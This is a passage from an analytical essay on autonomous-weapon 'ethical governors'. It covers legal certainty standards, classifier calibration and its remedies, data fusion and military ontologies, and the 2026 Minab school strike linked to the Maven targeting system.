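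Base rates also raise a question of fairness, because they make the system more or less certain about a person based on who else is nearby or who resembles them. Article 36 notes criticism that the categories behind some drone strikes have weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age". A high base rate for young men would similarly move every young man closer to the threshold, whatever he was doing.

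### Legal standards without numbers

The law does not specify a value for τ. Under Article 50 of the first Additional Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. If that covered any doubt at all, τ would have to be 1, and a weapon that relied on sensors could never fire at a person. Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never applied the rule this way. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol rejected amendments specifying when a person would stop counting as a civilian, and left the permissible level of doubt unsettled. The United Kingdom applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt" and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

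Until July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, and warned that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. They may still attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. What is reasonable may depend on the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage, which are roughly the considerations behind H and B.

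In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts in West Point's Articles of War, military lawyers disagreed about the change. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts objected that the new presumption goes further than the Protocol because it is not limited to cases of doubt. Michael Schmitt welcomed the revision and repeated his view that a more valuable target permits more uncertainty. Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, complained that the manual does not specify how much information overcomes the presumption. A programmer would face the same difficulty, because the presumption means a governor should hold fire when it has no evidence but does not set a value for τ.

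American forces have also used standards that sound more precise. In Afghanistan and Iraq, rules of engagement required "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military target. A 2013 policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty" about the target and "near certainty" that noncombatants would not be injured or killed. These standards were policy and could be stricter than the law.

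None of these standards is defined as a number. "Near certainty" is presumably higher than "reasonable certainty", but one engineer could program it as 0.95 and another as 0.999. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss describe, would rank the standards by type of target, using tiers borrowed from American search law. Attacks on enemy soldiers and equipment would require "reasonable suspicion", attacks on civilians taking part in the fighting a preponderance of the evidence, and attacks on unconventional targets away from active hostilities something like "clear and convincing" proof. A governor could keep its thresholds in that order, but someone would still have to assign numbers to most of the tiers.

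### Average accuracy and the individual case

Akay and colleagues invented a scenario in which an autonomous weapon encounters a light armored formation. The weapon can be deployed only if its classifier has an overall accuracy of at least 88%. They assumed this figure for the example, so it is not evidence that 88% is safe or lawful.

Overall accuracy is the share of all objects in a test that the classifier labels correctly, whereas λ is supposed to describe one object at one moment. If three-quarters of the test images were clear and the rest were smoky, a classifier that was right 98% of the time in clear views and 58% of the time in smoke would have an overall accuracy of 88%. A weapon that relied on this average would greatly overestimate the chance that it had identified a target in smoke correctly.

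Accuracy also counts every correctly labeled non-target, so it can be high even when mistakes about targets are frequent. In the scenario, the classifier recognizes 75% of targets and 92% of non-targets. Suppose it labels 1,000 objects, 100 of which are targets. It correctly flags 75 targets and wrongly flags 72 other objects. Its overall accuracy is about 90%, which meets the requirement, but a flagged object has only a 51% chance of being a target. If only 20 of the 1,000 objects are targets, software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. The classifier's accuracy would rise to about 92%, while the chance that a flagged object is a target would fall to 16%.

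An average can still help a military decide whether to field a system. Sparrow, writing about whether robots can recognize surrender, describes three standards a military could apply. A robot might have to do as well as soldiers do, do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or be nearly perfect. Sparrow does not choose among them, but argues that people need not limit what they demand of a machine to what humans can do. A robot could meet any of the three standards on average and still have poor grounds for a particular shot.

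### Looking again before firing

A system whose certainty about a target is below the threshold can also look for more evidence. Arkin's team suggested that the robot could use special tactics to do this. A drone might fly lower, for instance, or approach from another side. This fits the legal duty to verify targets. The U.S. Department of Defense added a section on that duty to its manual in 2023.

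More evidence can overcome even a low base rate. Where one person in fifty is a fighter, a single flag from the software described above means a 28% chance that the person flagged is a fighter. A second independent flag raises the chance to 88%, and a third to more than 99%. But three images taken from the same angle may not be independent, because the same shovel could look like a rifle in all of them. The quality of the evidence also matters. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment.

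Repeated looks can increase the risk of wrongly flagging a civilian if the system judges each look separately. If that risk is 5% on each independent look, the chance of at least one false flag in ten looks is about 40%. The system has to combine all ten readings, including those that suggest the person is a civilian, instead of waiting for one that passes. The perception system would have to do this because Arkin's governor has no memory of earlier checks.

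While the system waits, the target may escape or attack, and some doubts, such as whether an armed man belongs to a militia, may remain no matter how long a camera watches him. But if there is time, even a system that has passed the threshold has reason to look again. At a true certainty of 0.96, one attack in 25 would hit someone who was not an enemy, and a few more seconds of observation might prevent that mistake. Arkin's team proposed extra observation only for targets below the threshold.

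## Image classifiers that report too much confidence to a rule checker

The formula for τ assumes that λ is the true probability that a target is an enemy. In a weapon built today, λ would most likely come from a neural network that classifies camera or radar images. Such networks often report more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

### From pixels to a score

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes them through many layers of weighted sums. The last layer produces one number for each class. For example, it might produce 4 for "soldier", 1 for "civilian" and 0 for "animal". A function called softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. The resulting scores add up to 1, and "soldier" gets 0.94.

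This score looks like a probability, but the calculation doesn't compare it with how often the network is right. If the last layer had produced 8, 2 and 0, the network would have chosen the same class with a score of 0.997. Training pushes the numbers apart because the usual objective rewards a higher score for the correct class even when the network already classifies the image correctly. Confidence can therefore keep rising after accuracy on new images stops improving.

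Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Its most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a system reports 1,000 detections at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and reports another 1,000 at 60% confidence and gets 58% right. Its ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.02, or 0.085. A weapon with τ at 0.95 would act only on the detections reported at 95%, where the gap is 0.15, nearly twice the ECE.

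ECE also covers only the objects that a detector reports. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) cites earlier criticism that the usual way of evaluating detectors neglects the objects they miss. A civilian the detector misses gets no confidence score, so even a perfectly calibrated system could overlook many people.

### Recent measurements

Overconfidence has been a known problem since at least 2017, when Guo and colleagues showed that a simple rescaling of a classifier's scores could correct it (Ferdous, 2026, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*). Recent tests show that a classifier that is well calibrated on clear images may not stay that way when conditions change.

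Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on four sets of satellite and aerial scenes. On clean images the networks averaged 84% accuracy, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly around 0.04. The researchers then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity.

| Added corruption | Average accuracy at level 3 | Average accuracy at level 5 |
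|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

The fall in accuracy is unsurprising, since nobody could classify a scene through complete cloud cover, but the networks' confidence did not fall with it. At the highest level of cloud, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost every network was overconfident. The networks' calibration ranking on clean images was also a poor guide to their ranking under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 at level 3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The scenes were not military and the corruptions were synthetic, but a military that chose a classifier by its calibration in good weather could likewise end up with one that is poorly calibrated under cloud.

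Zhang and Su studied a task closer to a weapon's, finding people in infrared images from drones. Each person filled less than 0.1% of the image on average. Calibration error was fairly low by their measure, at about 0.07, but it depended on what counted as a correct detection. The usual test divides the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two cover. If a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, it scores 0.30, below the usual threshold of 0.5, even though it is visibly on the person. When they trained a detector to match its confidence to this test, calibration got worse because the training lowered the scores of good detections.

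They also cut people out of some images and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, into others. Moving a person from a scene with low thermal contrast to one with high contrast raised the detector's confidence by about 0.15, and the opposite move lowered it by about 0.11. A governor that received these scores might permit an attack on someone on cool ground but block an attack on the same person beside a warm vehicle.

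Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can be much more overconfident. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model compressed to run on small devices, as a drone might require. On 2,000 questions about photographs, its average confidence was 0.999 but its accuracy was 55.6%. Every answer fell in the top confidence bin, so a τ of 0.95 would have let through all 888 errors. A smaller model was underconfident on a captioning task. Its confidence was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63, although Erol's lenient scoring counted 92% of its captions as correct. The same τ would have rejected nearly all its captions.

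Larger commercial models are also overconfident. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six other models to pick out a described dog, basket or abstract shape from a set of similar pictures. The models reported lower confidence when they had less information, but their confidence often still exceeded their accuracy. The gap was especially wide when they started with a vague description, or none, and had to ask questions. A weapon told to find "the man in the dark jacket" would face a similar problem if several men fit the description.

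Some systems do better. In *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search*, a 2026 paper on searching for objects, GPT-4o-mini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047 when identifying the colors, shapes and patterns of synthetic targets. That was the best result from six ways of asking the model for its confidence, and the pictures were far simpler than a battlefield. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with a threshold for declining to answer. The threshold worked as it should on images from a different source, where the share of minivans the classifier declined to label rose from 2.4% to 25%, while mistakes increased much less.

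### From a score to an assertion

Of the 1,000 detections that a system reports at 95% confidence, about 50 would be wrong if the system were well calibrated. If it is right only 80% of the time, 200 are wrong. With τ at 0.95, all 1,000 pass, and the evidence generator posts "Target Is Discriminated" for each. The rule checker cannot distinguish the 200 wrong detections from the correct ones, so it passes all 1,000 if an obligation applies and no prohibition does.

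Better calibration would not fully solve this problem, because turning a score into a true-or-false assertion discards the uncertainty that later steps need. Suppose the system identifies ten people as soldiers, and each has a 0.95 probability of being one. The expected number of non-soldiers among them is 0.5, or two if the probability is 0.80. The damage estimator could use these numbers to choose a smaller weapon or reject the attack, but it receives only the label "soldier" for all ten.

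Uncertainty also accumulates when a rule depends on several facts, but the interpreter treats the combination as certain. If three assertions each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 86% when their errors are independent. It can range from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the errors tend to occur together.

The loss is most dangerous for facts that should stop an attack. Suppose a building has a 20% chance of being a hospital and the threshold for hospitals is 0.95. The evidence generator posts nothing, and the prohibition on attacking hospitals evaluates to false, just as it would for an empty field. Each class has its own threshold τ, so engineers could set a much lower one for hospitals. That would prevent this error but cause more false alarms, and the interpreter would still treat a 20% chance and a 99% chance alike.

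### Unfamiliar inputs

Softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes a network was trained to recognize, so an object outside those classes still receives a full set of scores. If the only classes are soldiers, civilians and animals, an image of a scarecrow is scored as some mix of those three. One class can score much higher than the others, because training sets the boundaries between classes, and a strange image can fall far from any boundary while resembling nothing in the training data.

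In *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), a standard network placed unfamiliar objects close to its internal representations of known classes, and its uncertainty about them overlapped heavily with its uncertainty about familiar galaxies. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that networks trained on photographs had a large expected calibration error (ECE), above 0.55, when they classified sketches of the same kinds of objects. One explanation, in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), is that networks rely on fine visual patterns as shortcuts, and new conditions change these patterns more than an object's overall shape.

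On a battlefield, dust, snow, smoke or a replacement camera could have this effect. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Camouflage removes or disguises the features that a network uses to recognize a target. A decoy supplies those features without the target, so the network may report high confidence because it has detected what it was trained to detect. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in radar images, lists new target types, unseen conditions, different sensors and deliberate interference among the problems such software must handle. Tests conducted before a war cannot include the disguises that an enemy will invent in response to the weapon.

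### What the remedies guarantee

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, in which engineers divide the numbers from the last layer by a constant T before applying softmax. With T at 2, the outputs 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "soldier" falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labeled images, so how well the correction works depends on how closely those images match the ones the weapon encounters. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, a T fitted to clean images left the average ECE of networks trained on satellite or aerial images almost unchanged under medium cloud, at 0.403 instead of 0.400.

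Temperature scaling can also make overconfidence worse. Ferdous tested a small vision-language model on photographs of food. In severe darkness its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while its average stated confidence stayed at 0.87. The model had been slightly underconfident on clean images, so the T fitted to them raised its confidence. This reduced ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it in severe darkness from 0.650 to 0.756. No single T could have corrected both conditions, because confidence needed to rise on clean images and fall on dark ones.

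An ensemble trains several networks and averages their scores. When the networks disagree, the average is less extreme, which tends to reduce confidence in doubtful cases. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, ensembles of five helped somewhat under medium cloud, but for one network the ensemble reduced ECE by 0.026 at level 3 and increased it by 0.027 at level 5. The five members differed only in their final layer, so more varied ensembles might do better. But *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that ensembles were poorly calibrated and less accurate when detecting objects in three dimensions.

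Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee by replacing the single label with a set of possible labels. Engineers take n labeled images that the network has not trained on and calculate 1 minus the score of the correct class for each. To let the set omit the correct label up to 5% of the time, they sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff q. For each new image, the set includes every label that scores at least 1 − q. If q is 0.9 and the network scores a person 0.85 for "fighter" and 0.15 for "civilian", the set contains both labels, and a governor could hold fire.

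The set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time, even if the network is badly calibrated. This guarantee holds only if the new images are exchangeable with the labeled ones, which roughly means they come from the same source under the same conditions. Fog, a new sensor or a change in enemy tactics can void it without any warning from the system.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all images, including those on which the weapon would never fire. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people receive both labels and 100 receive only "fighter". If 50 of those 100 are civilians, the sets still include the correct label for 950 people, which meets the guarantee, but half of the people the weapon may attack are civilians. Engineers can calculate a separate cutoff for each class, so that on average at most 5% of civilians have "civilian" left out of their sets. In a place with 20 fighters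 and 980 civilians, that would still allow 49 civilians to be labeled only "fighter".

A system can also check whether an image is unfamiliar before relying on its score. Many methods measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of its training images, and the governor could block an attack when the distance is too great. Lehmann and colleagues consider such signals more promising than the network's own confidence. Under severe corruption, declining to classify the least confident 10% of images barely improved accuracy, because the networks were confident in so many of their errors. But the internal representations in some of the networks changed little when the image deteriorated, which could weaken a distance check too. A good decoy may also pass the check because it is designed to look familiar.

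Other sensors may help where a camera fails. Radar can penetrate cloud, and *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that a system combining radar with optical images kept its confidence close to its accuracy in cloudy regions.

Finally, the rule system could keep the probabilities. Probabilistic logic attaches a probability to each assertion and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts under which the rules permit an attack. If a target has a 96% chance of being an enemy and an independent 20% chance of being next to a hospital, the chance that it is an enemy and not next to a hospital is 0.96 × 0.80, or about 77%. A governor that required 95% would block this attack, but Arkin's interpreter would permit it if the hospital's 20% probability fell below its threshold.

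The calculation is exact for the probabilities it receives, but it cannot correct them. If the true chance that the target is an enemy is 80%, the answer should have been 64%. The system also needs information about which errors tend to occur together, since one blurred image may affect several assertions. It assigns no probability to a hospital that nobody thought to include.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) applies a related idea to perception, combining color and infrared video of drones while preserving the uncertainty of each. The combined system had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057, better than infrared alone at 0.082 but no better than color alone. Most of the test footage contained a drone, so any detector that confidently reports one will look well calibrated.

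### What an object is and what it means

All these remedies address errors about what is in an image. Erol had a language model sort 100 of the compressed model's wrong answers by type, comparing them with the correct answers without seeing the images. Of the answers that fell into the three main categories, 28% missed a prominent object, 20% relied on what such scenes usually contain, and 52% identified the right kind of object but got its color, number or action wrong. A weapon that got an action wrong could confuse a man putting down a rifle with a man raising one.

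A correct description can still lead to an unlawful attack. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area, detects radar signals and dives at any radar that its database does not list as friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on a school roof. Even if it identified every radar correctly, with perfectly calibrated confidence, it could still attack the school.

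In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained vision-language models to report one confidence for what they see and another for their reasoning. For one model, average expected calibration error (ECE) across thirteen benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098. A governor could use the two numbers to decide whether to move the camera or ask a person for advice. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the same training method and found that the lower ECE did not mean the models' confidence followed what they had seen and reasoned, and that the connection was weakest for vision.

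Measuring calibration also requires correct answers to compare with the predictions. Engineers can check whether an object was a radar. Labeling a thousand images by whether each person was taking a direct part in the fighting would be much harder, because lawyers and officers would disagree about many of them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies such ambiguous labels as a separate source of calibration error. If engineers used the majority opinion of a panel of officers as the correct answer, a confidence of 95% would at best mean a 95% chance that the panel would agree with the network, and the panel could be wrong about the law.

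## Where the facts come from: data fusion, situation assessment and military ontologies

A single image is not enough to establish most of the assertions on a governor's blackboard. "Target Within Killzone" depends on where an object is relative to a line that a staff officer drew before the mission. "Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark" also depends on a record of which buildings are landmarks, which may be years old. The scenario supplied these facts in Arkin's tests, but in the field they would come from data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors and sources into one picture of objects and their relations.

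### From signals to relations

Engineers commonly describe this work with the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US Defense Department committee that drew up the first version in the 1980s. A revision in the late 1990s added a level for raw signals, making five levels.

| Level | What the system estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Signals | Whether a reading contains anything of interest | A warm patch stands out in a thermal image |
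| 1: Objects | What each object is, where it is and how it is moving | A parked truck, 15 meters inside the kill zone |
| 2: Relations | How the objects relate to one another | The men beside the truck are unloading it |
| 3: Likely effects | What may happen next, and what an action would change | The truck will reach the bridge in ten minutes |
| 4: Management | Which further data to collect | A drone should look from the north |

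At level 1, suppose a radar and a camera both detect a truck near the edge of a kill zone. The radar places it 31 meters inside the boundary with a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 meters. The camera places it 11 meters inside with a typical error of 10 meters. The standard method weights each position by 1 divided by the square of its error, so the camera counts four times as much as the radar:

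(1 × 31 + 4 × 11) / 5 = 15 meters

The combined position has an error of about 9 meters, smaller than the error of either sensor alone. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the truck has about a 95% chance of being inside the zone. So even the easiest assertion for a governor to check starts out as a probability, which the evidence generator has to round to "true".

The calculation also assumes that both sensors detected the same truck. Errors of this size would often put two readings of one truck 20 meters apart, but two vehicles parked side by side would also produce readings like these. If the radar had detected a bus and the camera a tank, the software would create one object, label it a tank and place it between the two. The bus would be missing from the situation model, and the damage estimator could not count its passengers.

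Level 2 is harder because it concerns how objects relate to each other. A detector can find a man, a rifle and a pair of raised arms, but the man is surrendering only if he is showing the soldiers facing him that he will stop fighting. He might raise his arms the same way to halt his own comrades. To tell these apart, software would have to represent whom he is facing, whether he knows they are there, whether the rifle is within reach and what the men around him are doing. It would have to infer this from the list of objects and positions, which doesn't include it.

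In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, published a similar scheme for people, which divides situation awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Its levels correspond only roughly to those of the JDL model, because the JDL model describes processing in a machine and Endsley's describes a person's knowledge. Together the two schemes roughly indicate how much interpretation each assertion needs.

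| Assertion | What the system has to establish | JDL level | Endsley's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is within the kill zone | Position relative to a boundary | 1 | Perception |
| Target is an enemy tank | Type of vehicle and whose it is | 1 | Perception |
| Target is near a cultural landmark | Two positions, and a correct record of the building | 1, plus stored data | Perception |
| Target is a muster | That several people form a group of soldiers | 2 | Comprehension |
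| Target is a fighter without a uniform | What the person is doing, and for whom | 2 | Comprehension |
| Target has surrendered | What the person is communicating to the other side | 2 | Comprehension |
| Expected harm is excessive | Effects of the attack, and their value | 3, plus a judgment | Projection |
| Area has been searched for hospitals | Where the sensors have looked, and when | 4 | No direct equivalent |

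Engineers have much better methods for level 1 than for levels 2 and 3. A governor's information about a target's location is therefore much more reliable than its information about several facts that would protect a person.

Perception can also be difficult, at least for people. In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley classified errors of situation awareness in aviation incident reports and found that about three-quarters were failures of perception. The most common cause was not looking at available information.

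### One report counted twice

Bayesian updating requires independent reports, and a fusion system may not record where each report came from. Suppose a system gives a truck a 10% chance of carrying weapons for a militia, which means odds of 1 to 9. A drone crew then reports that men loaded long crates onto it, and this report is 19 times as likely for a weapons truck as for an ordinary one. The odds rise to 19 to 9:

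19 / (19 + 9) ≈ 68%

An analyst at headquarters includes the crew's report in a daily summary. An allied force receives the summary and sends the information back as its own intelligence. If the software treats this as a second independent report, it multiplies by 19 again, and the odds become 361 to 9:

361 / (361 + 9) ≈ 98%

The truck has passed a threshold of 0.95 without any new observation. The governor would be unable to detect this, because it receives only the assertion.

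Designers can label every report with its origin and have the software discard repeats. This fails if a summary drops the label or an intelligence service removes it to protect a source. A more cautious method raises each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. For two reports of equal weight, 19^½ × 19^½ = 19, so the probability stays at 68% even if both came from the same crew. But it also stays at 68% if two crews saw the crates independently, when the correct probability is 98%.

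Pieces of evidence can also depend on each other when no report has been repeated. Software might label four blurred vehicles as trucks, infer from those labels that they form a supply convoy, and then use the convoy as evidence that each vehicle is a truck. People do something similar. In the firefight Ramos describes, a machine-gun team may have been more likely to see movement because it had heard the snipers report it.

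### What an ontology adds

Reports also have to use terms consistently. One database might list a building as a "clinic", another as a "medical post" and a third under a numeric code. Arkin's interpreter would treat these as unrelated symbols. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain and how they can be related. If it classifies every clinic and medical post as a medical facility, a reasoner (software that draws logical conclusions from the ontology) can apply one prohibition to all of them.

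In January 2024, data officials from the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies adopted two ontologies as baseline standards. The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which the philosopher Barry Smith and colleagues developed, has a few dozen very general categories. It distinguishes things that persist, such as a building, from processes that unfold over time, such as an attack. The Common Core Ontologies extend BFO with terms for people, organizations, equipment, facilities, places, events and information. If a navy and an intelligence agency both build their vocabularies on these ontologies, they can combine their data with less translation.

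BFO's distinction between qualities and roles is useful for the law of war. A quality, such as the shape of a roof, belongs to the thing itself, and a sensor can often measure it. A role depends on circumstances outside the thing, which can gain or lose the role without any physical change. "Military objective" fits this definition. A school where troops store ammunition has that role only while they use it that way. An ontology can represent this correctly, but someone still has to find out which role the building has now.

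The Common Core Ontologies also distinguish a thing from information about it. A record that calls a building a barracks can have its own author, date and source. If another record calls the building a school, the software can keep both records and flag the disagreement. Designers could make the software detect such conflicts automatically by declaring that nothing can be both a barracks and a school. That rule would be too strict if soldiers had moved into a working school, so it makes more sense to send the conflict to a person than to have the software choose.

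In each case the reasoner compares statements with other statements. If every database contains the same error, the data are perfectly consistent.

### Missions written as graphs

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, used an ontology to check a robot's whole mission in advance. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) divide the robot's software into three levels, much like a ship's crew. The execution level carries out single commands such as "Left rudder 30 degrees". The tactical level combines commands into tasks such as searching an area. The strategic level chooses the next task, as a captain would, and most of the ethical rules apply there.

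A mission is a graph of goals connected by arrows, and each goal has three exits. The robot takes the "succeed" exit when it has achieved the goal. It takes the "fail" exit only after a final failure, so an engine that does not start at the first attempt does not count. It takes the "constraint" exit when it recognizes that continuing would break a rule. For example, an unmanned boat looking for an enemy vessel might ask its commander for permission to attack if it finds one, return to port if its radar breaks down for good, and withdraw if fishing boats come too close.

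Arkin's governor blocks an unlawful attack and then triggers replanning. In the Naval Postgraduate School design, planners write down in advance what the robot should do instead, and a commander can read the graph before the mission. This makes the robot's behavior easier to predict, but the robot has no prepared response to problems the planners did not foresee.

The researchers write missions in a structured language that other software translates into runnable code. They also translate each mission into an ontology, in which the relation "canExecute" means that a vehicle can complete a goal and "canIdentify" means that it can recognize an imminent breach of a constraint. A reasoner can then check that the vehicles can achieve the mission's goals, that no robot breaks a constraint on any path through the graph, and that at least one path might succeed. A constraint can also require the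 robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

These proofs depend heavily on "canIdentify". Someone declares that a vehicle can recognize a breach, and the reasoner treats this as true. Brutzman and colleagues leave the description of what a breach looks like to text and diagrams outside the ontology. They acknowledge assuming that a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognize an imminent breach, much as Arkin's team assumed accurate target discrimination. They also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. The group had tested its earlier robot control work at sea with two underwater vehicles, but the paper reports no test of whether a robot could recognize a breach.

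Still, the relation requires designers to state an assumption that is easy to overlook in Arkin's rules. Before a mission with a constraint on surrender can pass the check, someone has to declare that the vehicle can recognize surrender, and a commander can ask for the evidence. A yes or no is not enough, because a vehicle might recognize surrender in daylight at 50 meters but not at night.

The ontology language, OWL, also caused problems. It makes an open-world assumption, so it treats a missing fact as unknown, whereas Arkin's interpreter treats it as false. Suppose a rule requires every goal to have a vehicle that can execute it, and the planner does not name one. An OWL reasoner may infer that some unnamed vehicle exists instead of reporting the mistake. OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing, so if a planner lists two next steps where the rule permits one, the reasoner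 may conclude that they are the same step. The researchers were exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid these results.

The open-world assumption suits a battlefield better than it suits plan checking, where it is awkward because a finished plan should be complete. If the map showed no hospital, an OWL reasoner could not conclude that there was none nearby, so a governor that required this conclusion before firing would hold fire.

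### The object model in Maven

The largest data-fusion system known to have supported recent US strikes is the Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* lists satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and more than 150 other feeds among its inputs. The Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

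Maven addresses a shortage of analysts' time to review imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. It also cites the satellite company Maxar's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

Palantir's public product documentation describes a data model that the company calls the Ontology. It has four main elements:

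- An object type is a kind of thing, such as a building.
- A property is a fact about an object, such as its location or use.
- A link type is a relation between objects, such as the one between a building and the unit based there.
- An action type is a change that a user may make, such as nominating a building as a target.

The customer defines the types, and the result is closer to a database design than to a logical theory like BFO. Maven's list of types and its rules for ranking targets are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether every building has a "date of last verification" property, or whether a missing date prevents a nomination.

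In this kind of model, one object can draw its properties from several datasets. For example, a building's position might come from last week's satellite pass and its recorded use from an analyst's entry ten years ago. Unless the screen shows the age of each property, both will look up to date.

### Fixed categories, unclear terms and old records

The designers of any such model choose its categories in advance. If the model has categories for hospitals, schools and mosques but none for a bakery where two hundred people wait in line every morning, the software may record the bakery as an ordinary building. Designers can add the missing category later, but the list of things that might matter has no obvious end, which is one aspect of the frame problem.

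A category such as direct participation in hostilities can also lack a clear boundary. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position as taking part, but not one who drives it from a factory to a port. Delivering it to a warehouse ten kilometers behind the front falls somewhere between these examples. An ontology can define direct participation by a distance or a list of activities, and the computer will then give consistent answers, but the programmer's choice of definition does not settle the legal question. Some judgments about a person's role may also require weeks of observation.

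Stored facts have a further weakness, which is that they age even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 2% of the buildings in a target database change their use each year. After ten years without a check, the chance that a record is still correct is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

If a building was certainly a barracks when an analyst recorded it, the probability that it still is one would now be below a threshold of 0.95. Software could apply this formula and require a new check, provided it used the date of the last real check rather than the date somebody last opened or copied the file. Real rates of change vary a great deal, and in a war a building can empty or fill in an afternoon.

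### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, 120 of them children, and Klare reports more than 170 dead. US officials have told reporters that the United States carried out the strike, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

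The missiles were not autonomous weapons as the US directive defines them, and no published account mentions an ethical governor. People chose the targets with Maven's help. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said the stored information was largely at fault, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Torpey. US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years and still cataloged it as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the neighboring base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer field and playground markings.

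One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database for targeting, so the remarks never reached the people who prepared the strike. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. This was a failure of fusion, because the correct information was available in several places but nobody connected it to the record the planners were using.

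The officials also blamed excessive trust in Maven. The outdated record went into the system with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for further checks. If 1% of the records behind 1,000 strikes were wrong, ten strikes would hit the wrong kind of target.

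A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. The officials' account can also be true, because software can work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. A chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, although early reports had suggested that one picked the target.

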